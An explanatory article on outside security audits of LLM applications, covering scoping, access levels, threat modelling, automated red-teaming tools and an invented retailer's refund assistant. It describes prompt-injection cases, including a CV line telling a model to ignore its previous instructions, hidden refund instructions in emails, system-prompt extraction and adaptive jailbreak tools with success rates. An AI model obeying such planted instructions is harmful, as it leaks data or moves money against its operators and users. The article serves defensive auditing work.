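# Third-party security audits of LLM applications: combining automated tests with expert review

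## What an outside security audit of an LLM application examines

In a third-party security audit of an LLM application, a firm that neither built nor operates the product attacks it with the developer's permission, judges how far the attacks got, and reports the weaknesses and recommended fixes in writing. A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An LLM application is a product built around an LLM, such as a support chatbot or an assistant that searches company files. It includes the prompts, retrieved data, tools, code and hosting as well as the model. Auditors examine all of these through automated tests and expert review. In an automated test, software generates, sends and scores attacks without a person handling each case. In an expert review, specialists read the design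 and code, attack by hand and interpret the results.

Auditors look at the whole application because the danger of a weakness depends on what surrounds the model. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous where the model can write to a database. However, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), many current approaches to red teaming focus on the model and neglect weaknesses that appear only in the working product.

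### The parts of an application

For example, a customer might log in to an online shop and type a question to its support assistant. The shop's code combines the question with the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), passages from the shop's documents and notes from earlier conversations, and sends all of it to the model as one text. The model returns either an answer or a request to run a tool, which is a function in the shop's code that can, for instance, look up an order or issue a refund. The code runs the function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns an answer for the customer.

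The model often comes from another company, and the shop cannot see inside it. Models can memorise rare passages from their training text and reproduce them, and further training on the shop's own data can weaken the provider's safeguards. A customer may also get the model to reveal its system prompt. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider this minor if the prompt holds only general guidance, but serious if it holds passwords or private data. They advise assuming that outsiders can recover any prompt and keeping secrets elsewhere.

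When an application retrieves documents, the search may return a file that the customer has no right to see, or someone who can add to the collection may plant text in it. Both problems can persist through memory, the notes that an application keeps between conversations. One customer's details can appear in another's conversation, and a planted instruction can keep working long after the attacker has left.

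Tools let bad text trigger actions, and user accounts are supposed to limit which actions each user can trigger. An audit therefore checks whether the code enforces those limits or only describes them to the model. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, from the security firm NVISO, shows how describing them can fail, using a deliberately vulnerable chatbot. An administrator may use three tools, but a test user may use only the weather lookup. The code passes each user's role to the model but doesn't check permissions itself. When an attack message sent as the test user claimed that the writer was new in procurement and needed the vendor rate sheets, the model fetched the mock document.

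An audit also covers the application's hosting and ordinary code, including its servers, login pages and software libraries. In March 2026, a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that dozens of AI frameworks use to reach their models, stayed on a public software index for three hours. Developers downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in that period, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

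### The basic attacks

Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types it into the application. In the indirect form, it arrives in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker may never use the application. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model follows that line as an instruction, although the developer meant the CV to be data.

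A jailbreak gets a model to break its safety rules, for instance through role-play or an unusual encoding. The term overlaps with prompt injection, since an injection may aim to cause a jailbreak, but injections can also aim to steal data or misuse tools. In an application without tools, a jailbreak only produces text that the developer would not want published, but if the application has tools, it can also cause the application to read, send or delete data.

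An auditor who reports a data leak needs to identify where the data came from, because the remedy depends on the source. If the auditor writes only "the chatbot revealed personal data", the developer won't know what to fix. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a defence against leaks of memorised training data does not stop a search function from returning too much, and that access controls on the search function do not protect secrets in the system prompt.

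Excessive permissions make the other attacks worse. A common rule of thumb is the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": if an application can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, an attacker can steal data with a single injected prompt. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an application any two of these properties and requires human approval for the third. Auditors can use both rules to find the riskiest paths, but not to declare an application safe, because attacks have already worked with only two of the properties present, as the researcher Ariel Fogel warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

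LLM applications still have ordinary software flaws, and a model can reopen some that web developers thought they had under control. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) lists cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser, and session hijacking among them. Other flaws don't involve the model. In March 2026 a startup called Codewall disclosed that it had broken into Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consultancy McKinsey. Its software agent had found 22 entry points that required no login, one of them open to SQL injection, an old attack in which a database executes an intruder's input as a command. The Stack reported that the flaw exposed over 46 million chat logs and 728,000 private files. Codewall's founder claimed that outside penetration tests had missed it for more than two years. McKinsey said that it fixed the flaw within hours and found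 no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. A security director at another company observed that the intruder could also have rewritten 95 system prompts, changing what the chatbot told every employee. Auditors who only typed hostile messages into the chat window would probably have found none of these problems.

### Why a pass-or-fail test fits badly

A conventional software test pairs an input with the correct output. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) gives the example of a discount function that must return 10 for an input of 100. A request to summarise meeting notes has no single correct output. The same request can also produce different outputs, because the model computes a probability for each possible next token and the application usually picks at random among the likely ones. If an attack works one time in twenty, a single test has a 95% chance of missing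 it.

Because a model's responses are partly random, testers repeat attacks and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) recommends that reports give either that rate or the conditions for reproducing the attack, along with what the attacker needed and what harm followed. It counts a model's error as a successful attack only if an adversary could feasibly cause it. Developers can reduce the randomness for test runs, but a more predictable model can still break the rules.

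Repeating the same tests does not reveal failures on wordings that nobody tried. NVISO describes a team whose chatbot had one rule, never to reveal its system prompt. The team had loaded its test suite with known jailbreaks, and coverage looked fine. Two days after launch, a user extracted the prompt with a variation on role confusion that the suite lacked.

A single audit covers one version of the application, as it was on the dates of testing. The provider may update the underlying model even when the application's own code has not changed, and the developer may edit the prompt or add documents the week after the audit. *Reality Check* (2025) suggests testing periodically to see whether updates have made new exploits possible or weakened safeguards that used to work.

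Prompt injection is also harder to fix than SQL injection. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never executes a user's input. LLMs have no equivalent because, as David C explains, the model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, with no inherent distinction between instruction and data. Training a model to prioritise the developer's instructions, or marking outside content as data, makes a successful injection less likely but still possible. OpenAI, whose Atlas browser acts on web pages for its users, has written that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

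Developers can limit the damage from prompt injection. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) tested this on a purpose-built web application with seven models, using attacks that tried to make the application's server fetch addresses it should not. A stricter prompt, with a list of permitted addresses and instructions to refuse others, stopped every direct attack, but in some cases it failed when the hostile instruction arrived inside data that a tool returned. The paper recommends having ordinary code check each action the model proposes and restricting what the application can reach over the network. Conventional testing suits such controls because, like a login check or a rate limit, they either hold or do not. An audit of an LLM application therefore includes many pass-or-fail tests alongside the statistical ones.

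### Penetration test, red teaming, audit, certification

Firms sell this work under several names, including penetration testing. NIST, the US standards institute, defines this in its *penetration testing* entry as a test in which assessors working under specific constraints try to circumvent a system's security features. A scan may list a possible weakness, whereas a penetration tester looks for evidence that an attacker could use it and tries to show what would follow.

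Red teaming originally meant emulating an adversary. In NIST's *red team* entry, an authorised group does this to test an organisation's security posture, including how well its defenders perform. AI developers use the term more broadly. The 2023 US executive order on AI, as quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), applied it to any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, including harmful or discriminatory outputs. Vendors use both senses. 7ASecurity's *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026) reserves "red teaming" for a targeted attack that tests detection and response, and uses "penetration testing" for the search for every possible vulnerability. NVISO includes classic web flaws, prompt injection and offensive output under "LLM red teaming". A buyer therefore learns more about an audit from its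 agreed scope than from its name.

In the language of standards, an audit is narrower than either. ERA, the EU's railway agency, reproduces a definition of an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. Such an auditor needs a written standard to audit against and might never attack anything. Security firms use the word more freely. 7ASecurity, for example, offers code audits and cloud audits as well as penetration tests. Certification goes further than an audit. ISO, the international standards body, defines it as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. A penetration test report carries no such assurance, however few weaknesses it lists. Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition of the certifier.

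### Who wants what from the report

The developer usually pays for the audit and wants weaknesses described precisely enough to reproduce and fix. It also wants a document to show buyers, who may be put off by a thorough list of weaknesses. The auditor's reputation could suffer if someone later breaks into the product, so the auditor has good reason to record what it did not test. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an open guide for practitioners, tells testers to do this.

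The model provider may not be a party to the contract, but only the provider can retrain a model it hosts, so it needs to know which weaknesses lie in the model and which in the developer's code. Customers want to know whether their own data is safe in the version they are about to use. A regulator needs evidence that the developer met a legal duty, and a report written as a list of repairs may be poor evidence of that.

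### The stages of an audit

An audit begins with an agreement on its scope and a threat model, which sets out what needs protection, from whom, and by which paths an attacker could reach it. Automated attacks usually come next. In the setup NVISO describes, one model writes an attack, the software sends it to the application, and another model, the judge, decides from the response whether the attack succeeded. A result the judge flags becomes a finding once a person has confirmed it and entered it in the report. Specialists also attack by hand. Auditors use both methods partly for economic reasons. In *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) note that people devise creative attacks, but that their cost limits the number and variety of cases. After the developer makes fixes, a retest checks whether they closed each finding.

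| Stage | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and threat model | Lists entry points, tools and software libraries | Agree on targets, limits and access; decide which harms matter |
| Automated attacks | Generates, sends, repeats and scores attacks | Choose the attackers' goals; set up test accounts; define success |
| Checking by hand | Sorts candidates and replays them | Read the exchanges; reject false alarms; look for successes the judge missed |
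| Expert testing | Records traffic and supplies attack tools | Read design and code; combine small flaws into a larger attack |
| Rating and report | Assembles logs and counts | Judge severity; explain causes; recommend fixes |
| Retest | Repeats the original attacks | Try new wordings; decide whether the fix removed the cause |

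## Setting the scope, the access and the threat model

Before testing starts, the developer and the auditor agree on what the testers may attack, what inside information they get and which harms matter most. These choices limit what the audit can find. For example, if the testers don't send the application any hostile emails, they can't report how it handles them.

An example with invented companies and numbers can illustrate the decisions. A retailer runs a support assistant that reads orders, help pages and customer emails, and can issue refunds of up to 100 euros. It hires an outside firm for 20 person-days: three for scoping, four for automated tests, three for checking the results by hand, six for expert testing, three for the report and one for the retest. Automated tests take only four days because software can send attacks with little human effort, while people have to read the results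 and follow them up.

### What the scope statement settles

A scope statement specifies which version of the application the auditor will test, and the code's version number alone is not enough to identify it. In *AI Red Teaming Methodology*, the procedure of the security firm Hacken, Ajayi asks clients for an inventory of their prompts, a list of tools with their permissions, the settings that control the model's randomness, and the versions of the model and its guardrails (filters that screen what enters or leaves the model). Without this record, nobody can tell at the retest whether an attack failed because of a fix or because the provider had updated the model.

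The statement also defines which parts of the system are in scope. Ajayi separates the model, the application, retrieval and memory, tools, login services, outside providers and hosting, and warns against assuming that a control in one layer protects another. In the invented engagement, the scope covers the assistant's code and prompt, the search over help pages, the order lookup, the email intake and the refund function. The auditor may examine what the assistant sends to the payment company but may not attack the company itself.

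Most of the testing takes place on a copy, where testers can trigger refunds without moving money and plant hostile text without reaching real customers. But the copy has to resemble the live product. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, and to send attacks through the application's own interface so that its filters are active. The invented retailer supplies a copy with made-up customers and a payment connection that records refunds without paying them. The copy needs at least two customers with orders so that testers can check whether one can see the other's data.

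Written rules govern how the testers behave. Ajayi's list includes limits on the rate and cost of requests, permitted data, emergency contacts, stopping conditions and clean-up. Cost limits matter more than in ordinary web testing because each attempt can use paid model calls, and an attack that traps the application in a loop can run up a large bill. In the invented engagement, the testers stop and phone the retailer if a real customer's data appears, a refund reaches the live payment system or the day's model bill passes the agreed limit. When they finish, they delete the emails and help pages they planted so that no hostile text stays in the search index.

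### Whose permission the auditor needs

The retailer can authorise attacks on its own code, but parts of the application run on other companies' systems. Permission to test the hosting is often easy to get. According to AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*, AWS customers may run penetration tests against their own infrastructure on the services Amazon lists, without prior approval.

Model providers can be stricter. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in a version from late 2025, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". It isn't clear whether this covers a test that the developer ordered and OpenAI did not, so a careful auditor asks for written consent. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, explicitly requires prior approval for any red teaming, including prompt injection. According to OpenRouter's *Red Teaming*, most providers' terms do not support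 such tests, and customers who run them without approval may be flagged for violations. A developer therefore has good reason to give the test copy its own account with the provider, because suspension of a shared account could also take the live assistant offline.

Outside testers have generally had weak legal protection. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford HAI policy brief, reviewed the policies of seven leading AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The brief is about independent researchers, who work without a contract. A hired auditor is in a stronger legal position, but a contract with the application's developer does not bind the model provider.

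Permission also has to cover the auditor's tools, since many send data to outside services. Ajayi forbids passing a client's prompts, outputs or credentials to such a service unless the agreed rules allow it. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, the documentation for a testing service, likewise tells users to submit only code and other assets they own or have express authority to test.

### What each level of access reveals

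Testers call their access black-box, grey-box or white-box depending on how much of the system's internals they can see. The following summarises Ajayi's definitions for LLM applications.

| Access | What testers receive | What they can find out | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Only the interface that users see | What an outsider can do to the whole product, filters included | Why an attack failed; actions that leave no trace in the answer |
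| Grey-box | Also the architecture, test accounts, logs, some configuration and limited source code | Which text reached the model, which tool it called and where something blocked the attack | Flaws in code they did not receive |
| White-box | Also the source code, prompts, tool configuration and details of data flows | Missing permission checks, even on paths that users rarely take | How the model will respond to wordings that nobody tried |

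Other authors use the same words differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as access to the model's internals, such as its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. It classes source code and documentation as "outside-the-box" access, as does *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts prompts, logs and records of tool calls as grey-box access if the auditor lacks the weights. An auditor with all of the retailer's code but no access to the hosted model's weights would therefore have white-box access under Ajayi's definition and grey-box access under the forensic one. A scope statement is clearer if it lists the actual files, logs and accounts.

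Casper and colleagues give several reasons why querying a system from outside is not enough. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and may not think of those that cause unusual failures. They cannot examine an input filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. When testers find a failure, they learn little about its cause. Testers who have the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a forbidden output, so they can search for attacks much more efficiently.

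In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They reason that the same training data or design can produce models that behave very differently, so only queries to the finished model give firm evidence about what people will use. Such queries also expose fewer trade secrets, and an auditor can apply the same procedure to different systems. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting each component. They concede that black-box tests can miss some things, such as whether the developer followed good practice, but they consider full access to the development process often unnecessary.

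Both papers want auditors to query the system, and both accept that some questions require more access. They differ on how much access to ask for by default. For an LLM application, the case for reading the code seems stronger. Cen and Alur's point about unpredictable models does not apply to a permission check, because a programmer can usually work out its effect by reading it. The developer is also paying for the audit and can protect its secrets by contract. The argument for access to weights matters less, because a developer who rents a model does not have them either. Testers can still compute an attack on an openly available model and try it on the rented one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 worked this way.

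In the hypothetical audit, the retailer gives the testers its source code, prompts and logs, while the model provider gives them access only through its normal interface. The testers record which attacks relied on inside knowledge, because a dishonest customer would have to guess that information.

### From threat model to test plan

To build a threat model, the auditor lists what needs protection and every place where an outsider's text can enter, then traces the text from each place to the data or actions it could reach. For the invented assistant, the main things to protect are other customers' details and the retailer's money. Outsiders' text most obviously enters through the chat window, but it can also enter through customer emails, and through order records if customers can type delivery notes into them.

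One path starts with an email. An attacker writes to customer support and hides an instruction to refund an order. The email intake stores the message, the assistant later reads it, the model requests a refund and the refund function pays. The testers examine each step separately:

1. They send the email through the real intake and look in the logs to see whether its text reached the model. If a filter removed it, the test has shown something about the filter but nothing about the model.
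2. If the text arrived, they check whether the model requested the refund. They repeat the attack with several wordings.
3. They call the refund function directly, without the model, and ask it to pay 101 euros or to refund an order that belongs to someone else. If it pays, the retailer has a flaw to fix even if the model refused every email.

The third step follows the OWASP AI Exchange, which recommends testing the checks on tool calls independently of the model. For document search, it similarly recommends that testers query the index with different users' credentials and record a failure if the search returns text the user is not allowed to see, even if the model then does not use it.

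The same reasoning for the other entrances produces a first test plan for the invented engagement:

| Untrusted text | What it could reach | What should stop it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Another customer's order | The order lookup accepts only the logged-in customer's orders | Ask for the order under various pretexts; call the lookup directly with another customer's order number |
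| Customer email | A refund | The refund function checks the order, the amount and earlier refunds | Send hidden instructions through the real intake; call the function with forbidden values |
| Delivery note | A refund or another customer's address | The same checks in the lookup and refund functions | Place an order with an instruction in the note, then ask the assistant about that order |
| Help page | The answers that all customers receive | Only authorised staff can edit pages | Try to edit a page from a customer account; plant a page as a staff member could and see which questions retrieve it |

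The plan also raises the business question of whether the 100-euro limit applies to each refund, order or customer. Code that checks only single refunds would allow many in a row, and a thousand successful emails could cost the retailer 100,000 euros. The auditor needs an answer before testing to know whether a second refund counts as a successful attack. For the same reason, Ajayi asks clients which actions must always require a person's approval or a check in code.

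Testers should confirm that the controls work in normal use before they attack the system. Otherwise, as OWASP AI Exchange points out, they can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked.

### What the OWASP lists add

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guides. The current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, released in August (OWASP, 2026), is a common starting point for audits. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten categories in order. Prompt injection is first, followed by leaks of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means that the application can do more than its job requires. The next three are risks from outside suppliers' components, poisoned data or models, and "unbounded consumption", meaning attacks that run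 up costs or slow the service. Misinformation is seventh and hidden context exposure is eighth. The last two are weaknesses in embeddings (the lists of numbers that many applications use to search their documents) and "improper output handling", which means that other software uses the model's output without checking it.

Hidden context exposure replaces the narrower category of leaked system prompts. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, written for the security vendor Akamai, Meiri (2026) explains that the new category also covers information such as tool descriptions, user roles and workflow rules. Akamai's research on more than 170 real assistants found that an assistant could refuse a direct request for sensitive data and still describe its tools and limits, which helps an attacker plan. Akamai has an interest in the category because it sells a product for detecting such probing,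 but the test takes little effort and is easy to add to an audit plan.

The ranking is a poor guide to how an auditor should divide the days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection leads because practitioners put it first, and that it would not make the top ten by number of recorded incidents alone. OWASP says companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks become public. That may be right, but the count could also be low because attackers seldom use prompt injection. It still deserves much of the audit time for the invented assistant, because outsiders can email text to a model that can pay out money.

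The OWASP AI Testing Guide is closer to a working manual. Version 1.0 appeared in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. It has 32 named tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. Some apply directly to the invented assistant, such as those for indirect prompt injection and the limits on an agent's behaviour. The test for poisoned training sets concerns a model that the retailer did not train, and the one for explainability has little to do with security. The auditor can go through all 32 and record why it leaves out any of them.

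Such lists help auditors notice what they forgot, but a tick next to "prompt injection" doesn't show where the testers injected anything. They may have typed a hundred attacks into the chat window and sent none by email. A general list also can't contain the retailer's own rules, such as the refund limit. The testing guide puts a chapter on threat modelling before the tests. This order is sensible because the threat model determines which paths to attack, and auditors can then use the list to check for gaps.

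### Cure53's audit of ExpressAI

A published audit of ExpressAI, a chat assistant from the VPN company ExpressVPN, shows how much depends on the scope. ExpressVPN advertises the assistant as private. Its models run inside enclaves, protected areas of a server that are meant to keep conversations secret even from whoever runs the machine. ExpressVPN hired the Berlin security firm Cure53 to examine the assistant, and *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure* (Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in 39 pages.

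Five senior testers spent 22 days on the audit. This is evidently a total for the team, since the tests took place within two calendar weeks in March 2026. The testers had white-box access, with source code and documentation, and worked against a staging site. ExpressVPN and Cure53 divided the work into five packages:

- the part that runs in the user's browser, including its encryption;
- the backend and its login and permission logic;
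- the enclaves, and the mechanism by which they prove which software they run;
- cryptography and the handling of keys;
- the configuration of the servers and cloud accounts.

The report has 19 entries. Cure53 classed six as vulnerabilities and 13 as weaknesses that would be harder to exploit. It rated three entries high, four medium, seven low and five informational.

ExpressVPN fixed 13 of the 19 reported issues, including all three rated high, and Cure53 verified the fixes. The company decided not to fix four, three of which concerned restrictions on outgoing network traffic. The fourth was a design choice that could let someone who obtained a user's password decrypt old chats. ExpressVPN accepted this risk so that users could keep access to those chats. The remaining two were false positives. One of them, about missing isolation between virtual machines, is also marked as fixed, so a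 reader can't tell whether the problem ever existed.

The most serious entries show what white-box access can contribute. The browser code was supposed to verify that an enclave was running the expected software, but it set the result to "trusted" without comparing anything. A black-box tester would probably have seen only a check that appeared to succeed. ExpressVPN said the code was left over from development. The testers also disguised a web address to get past a block-list, after which they could overwrite the enclaves' settings and put models out of service. They caused a similar failure with a specially made Word file that exploited a previously unknown flaw in the library that read it.

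None of the five packages tested how the models respond to hostile instructions. The report never uses the terms "prompt injection" or "jailbreak", and it uses "injection" only for SQL injection and similar attacks on ordinary code. In the closest test, the testers examined whether the application adequately checked database queries written by a model before running them on uploaded files. Such a check can limit the damage from a prompt injection, but testing it does not show how easily an attacker could cause one.

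This scope was reasonable for a product whose main promise is privacy, and the audit's title accurately names the client, cryptography and infrastructure. Cure53 concluded that ExpressAI meets its stated privacy objectives. That conclusion is evidence about the secrecy of stored and transmitted chats, but not about whether a stranger's document could manipulate the assistant's answers. Someone who hears only that ExpressAI underwent an "AI audit" could easily assume that Cure53 had covered both.

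The missing test for indirect prompt injection would have needed little new equipment. The testers triggered the flaw in the Word library by uploading a file and asking the assistant for something ordinary, such as a summary. In a sixth work package, they could have uploaded a document the same way, with instructions to the model in its text instead of a malicious style definition in its formatting.

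## Running the automated attacks and deciding how many

The test plan lists the paths an attacker could take, and the automated stage tries many attacks along each one. Auditors count both attack cases and attempts. An attack case is a distinct attack aimed at one goal, such as a particular email meant to trigger a refund. An attempt is one run of that case against the application.

### From attack text to log entry

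An automated test tool needs a source of attacks, a connector that delivers them to the application, a judge that scores the result and a log. In the invented engagement, one attempt on the email path runs as follows:

1. The tool resets the test copy, so that the assistant's memory is empty and no refunds are on record.
2. The source supplies an email with a hidden instruction.
3. The connector sends the email through the real intake, waits until the application has stored it, and asks the assistant an ordinary question that makes it read the message.
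4. The judge checks whether the payment record shows a refund.
5. The log stores the email, the response, every tool call, the model version, the time and the verdict.

Without the reset, one successful attack could cause the tool to miss the next. If the first attempt obtains a refund, the refund function should refuse a second one for the same order, and the tool would record the second attempt as a failure.

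The judge is most reliable when it can check a fact, such as an entry in the payment record. For data leaks, testers can plant a canary, a unique made-up string that would not otherwise appear in an answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this in *CodeIPI*, a test for programming agents that hides canaries in a sealed-off container and runs 35 samples with injected instructions and ten harmless ones. Other goals require a judgement about language. Purpura and colleagues describe keyword lists, which miss anything phrased differently; trained classifiers, which need examples of the harm in question; and LLM judges, which are easy to set up. All of these make mistakes, so a flagged result is provisional until a person confirms it.

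The auditor also has to define success before the run. In a contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a human competitor's attack counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. Automated attacks had to achieve only the attacker's task. The stricter rule makes sense if a victim would notice an unfinished job and report it. For the invented retailer, the looser rule fits better because a refund costs money whether or not the assistant also answers the question.

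### Three common tools and their owners

Many auditors start from free tools such as garak, which NVIDIA maintains with outside contributors. Version 0.18.0 was current in December 2026. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the tool has more than 190 probes, which send prompts designed to cause a particular failure, and detectors that look for that failure in the responses. It sends each prompt five times by default and keeps a separate log of successful attacks.

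Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside contributors develop PyRIT. Version 1.2.1, also current in December, combines a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for manual attacks and a programming framework. Microsoft's *PyRIT* lists connections through web requests and an automated browser, so testers can attack a complete application as well as a model on its own.

Each promptfoo plugin writes hostile inputs for one kind of weakness, and separate strategies change how those inputs are delivered, by encoding them or spreading them over a conversation. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins in six categories, including brand protection and legal compliance, which have little to do with security. A statement that the auditor "ran promptfoo" or "ran garak" therefore means little without a list of the tests selected.

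OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, which now describes itself as part of OpenAI and says its code is still open source. An auditor who uses Promptfoo to test an application built on an OpenAI model is relying on a tool owned by the model's provider. That doesn't make the results wrong, but customers should know about it, and using a second tool or the auditor's own attacks would reduce the dependence. The agreed rules on sending client data to outside services also apply, because the tester's program requests its attacks from a cloud service, according to Promptfoo's *Architecture*.

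### Fixed, mutated and adaptive attacks

The tools draw their attacks from three kinds of source, which differ mainly in cost and in how closely the attacks fit the application.

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed library of prepared attacks | Low: about one exchange with the application per attempt | Known attacks, which the developer may already have blocked | High: testers can send the same texts at the retest |
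| Mutation of known attacks | Slightly higher: software rewrites each text | New wordings, encodings and languages for the same ideas | High if the tool saves every variant |
| Attacker model that adapts to replies | High: each round needs the attacker, the application and usually a model as judge | Attacks fitted to this application, though the attacker may get stuck on one trick | Low: each search takes a different course, but testers can replay the attacks it found |

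Fixed attack libraries suit comparisons between versions, but they become outdated quickly. OpenAI trained an attacker model through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, partly because its newest models already scored near the maximum on the common robustness tests. *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that a test can no longer separate a strong defence from a weak one when nearly every model passes it. Mutating the attacks helps them get past filters that recognise particular phrases, but a defence that blocks the underlying idea will probably block most of the variants too.

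An adaptive attacker revises its text after each verdict from the judge. Some tools also build an attack over a whole conversation, beginning with harmless questions. In NVISO's promptfoo demonstration, 13% of test cases got past the chatbot's restrictions without an adaptive attacker, after a person had corrected the judge's verdicts. With one, about 27% did. These percentages would fit a suite of only 15 cases, with successes rising from two to four, so the gain could partly be luck.

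*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also automates the search for new attack methods. One of its two agents maintains the attack library. It searches recent research papers, scores the methods for novelty and reported success, and writes code for the promising ones. It then tries each new attack on sample requests and reworks any that succeeds on fewer than 30% of them. The other agent runs the tests. It writes test cases from a specific request or a broad category such as hate speech, chooses an attack for each, and tries other attacks after a failure. A memory records which attacks and combinations worked on similar cases and how many calls they needed.

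Zhou and colleagues started the library with four human-written attacks, and the library agent added eight. They then tested the system on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. The table shows the share of requests for which each method eventually got a forbidden answer. The last column shows the number of model calls needed to write and refine one test case against Llama.

| Method | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Calls per case |
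|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 28% | 14, after 82 in preparation |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (adaptive) | 67% | 76% | 2% | 8, after 60,000 in preparation |
| TAP (adaptive) | 60% | 66% | 5% | 762 |
| PAIR (adaptive) | 60% | 53% | 4% | 26 |
| Pliny (one fixed expert prompt) | 63% | 37% | 14% | Not given |

The two-agent design did best on Llama and Claude. Zhou and colleagues state that it had the highest success rate on every model, but AutoDAN-Turbo is ahead on GPT-4o in their own figures. More calls didn't necessarily help: on Llama, TAP used 29 times as many as PAIR for the same result. One fixed prompt written by a skilled person beat all the older adaptive methods on Claude. When Zhou and colleagues removed the attacks that the library agent had added, success on Llama fell from 82% to 75%, so the automatic search accounted for some of the effect, but not most of it.

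These results come from models released in 2024 and concern harmful text, with no tools or customer accounts involved. The paper lists agents as future work and warns that its system may find narrow weaknesses specific to one model. An auditor using the design on the invented assistant would have to replace the judge of harmful text with a check for refunds and leaked orders.

Attacks also transfer unevenly from one model to another. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse a contest with over 400 participants and 13 leading models, in which at least one attack succeeded against every model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that successful attacks on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the reverse. An auditor who saves money by developing attacks on a weak free model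 may therefore see them fail on the real application and wrongly conclude that it is secure.

### Checks on the ordinary code

Conventional tools can check much of the application without calling the model. A code scanner searches source code for dangerous patterns, such as a customer's text entering a database command. For an LLM application, testers can add rules that also treat the model's output as untrusted. In the invented engagement, such a rule flags any tool function that acts on an order number from the model without checking whose order it is.

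A dependency check compares the application's software libraries with public lists of known flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24226* (2026), for example, records that a flaw in TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA software for running language models, could let an attacker execute code. It lists the affected versions, so software can find the match in seconds. The invented retailer rents its model and doesn't need TensorRT-LLM, but a company that hosts its own model might.

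Such lists contain only reported flaws, so they would not have helped a developer who downloaded the backdoored LiteLLM package in its first minutes online. Other tools look for warning signs in how a project is run. MITRE's *Hipcheck 3.15.0 Release* (2026) describes one that assesses a project's practices and tries to detect malicious activity.

Fuzzing means sending a program many malformed or unexpected inputs and checking for crashes or broken rules. It suits file readers, such as the Word library that Cure53's testers exploited to disable ExpressAI's models. It also suits the invented refund function, which testers can call directly with negative amounts, missing order numbers, fractions of a cent and two simultaneous requests for the same order. After each call, software checks that the order's total refunds do not exceed its price. Thousands of these calls cost almost nothing because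 they don't use a model, and a single violation proves that the function is flawed.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Auditors need statistics to assess attacks on the model because the same attack can succeed on one attempt and fail on another. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability that they all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

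| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

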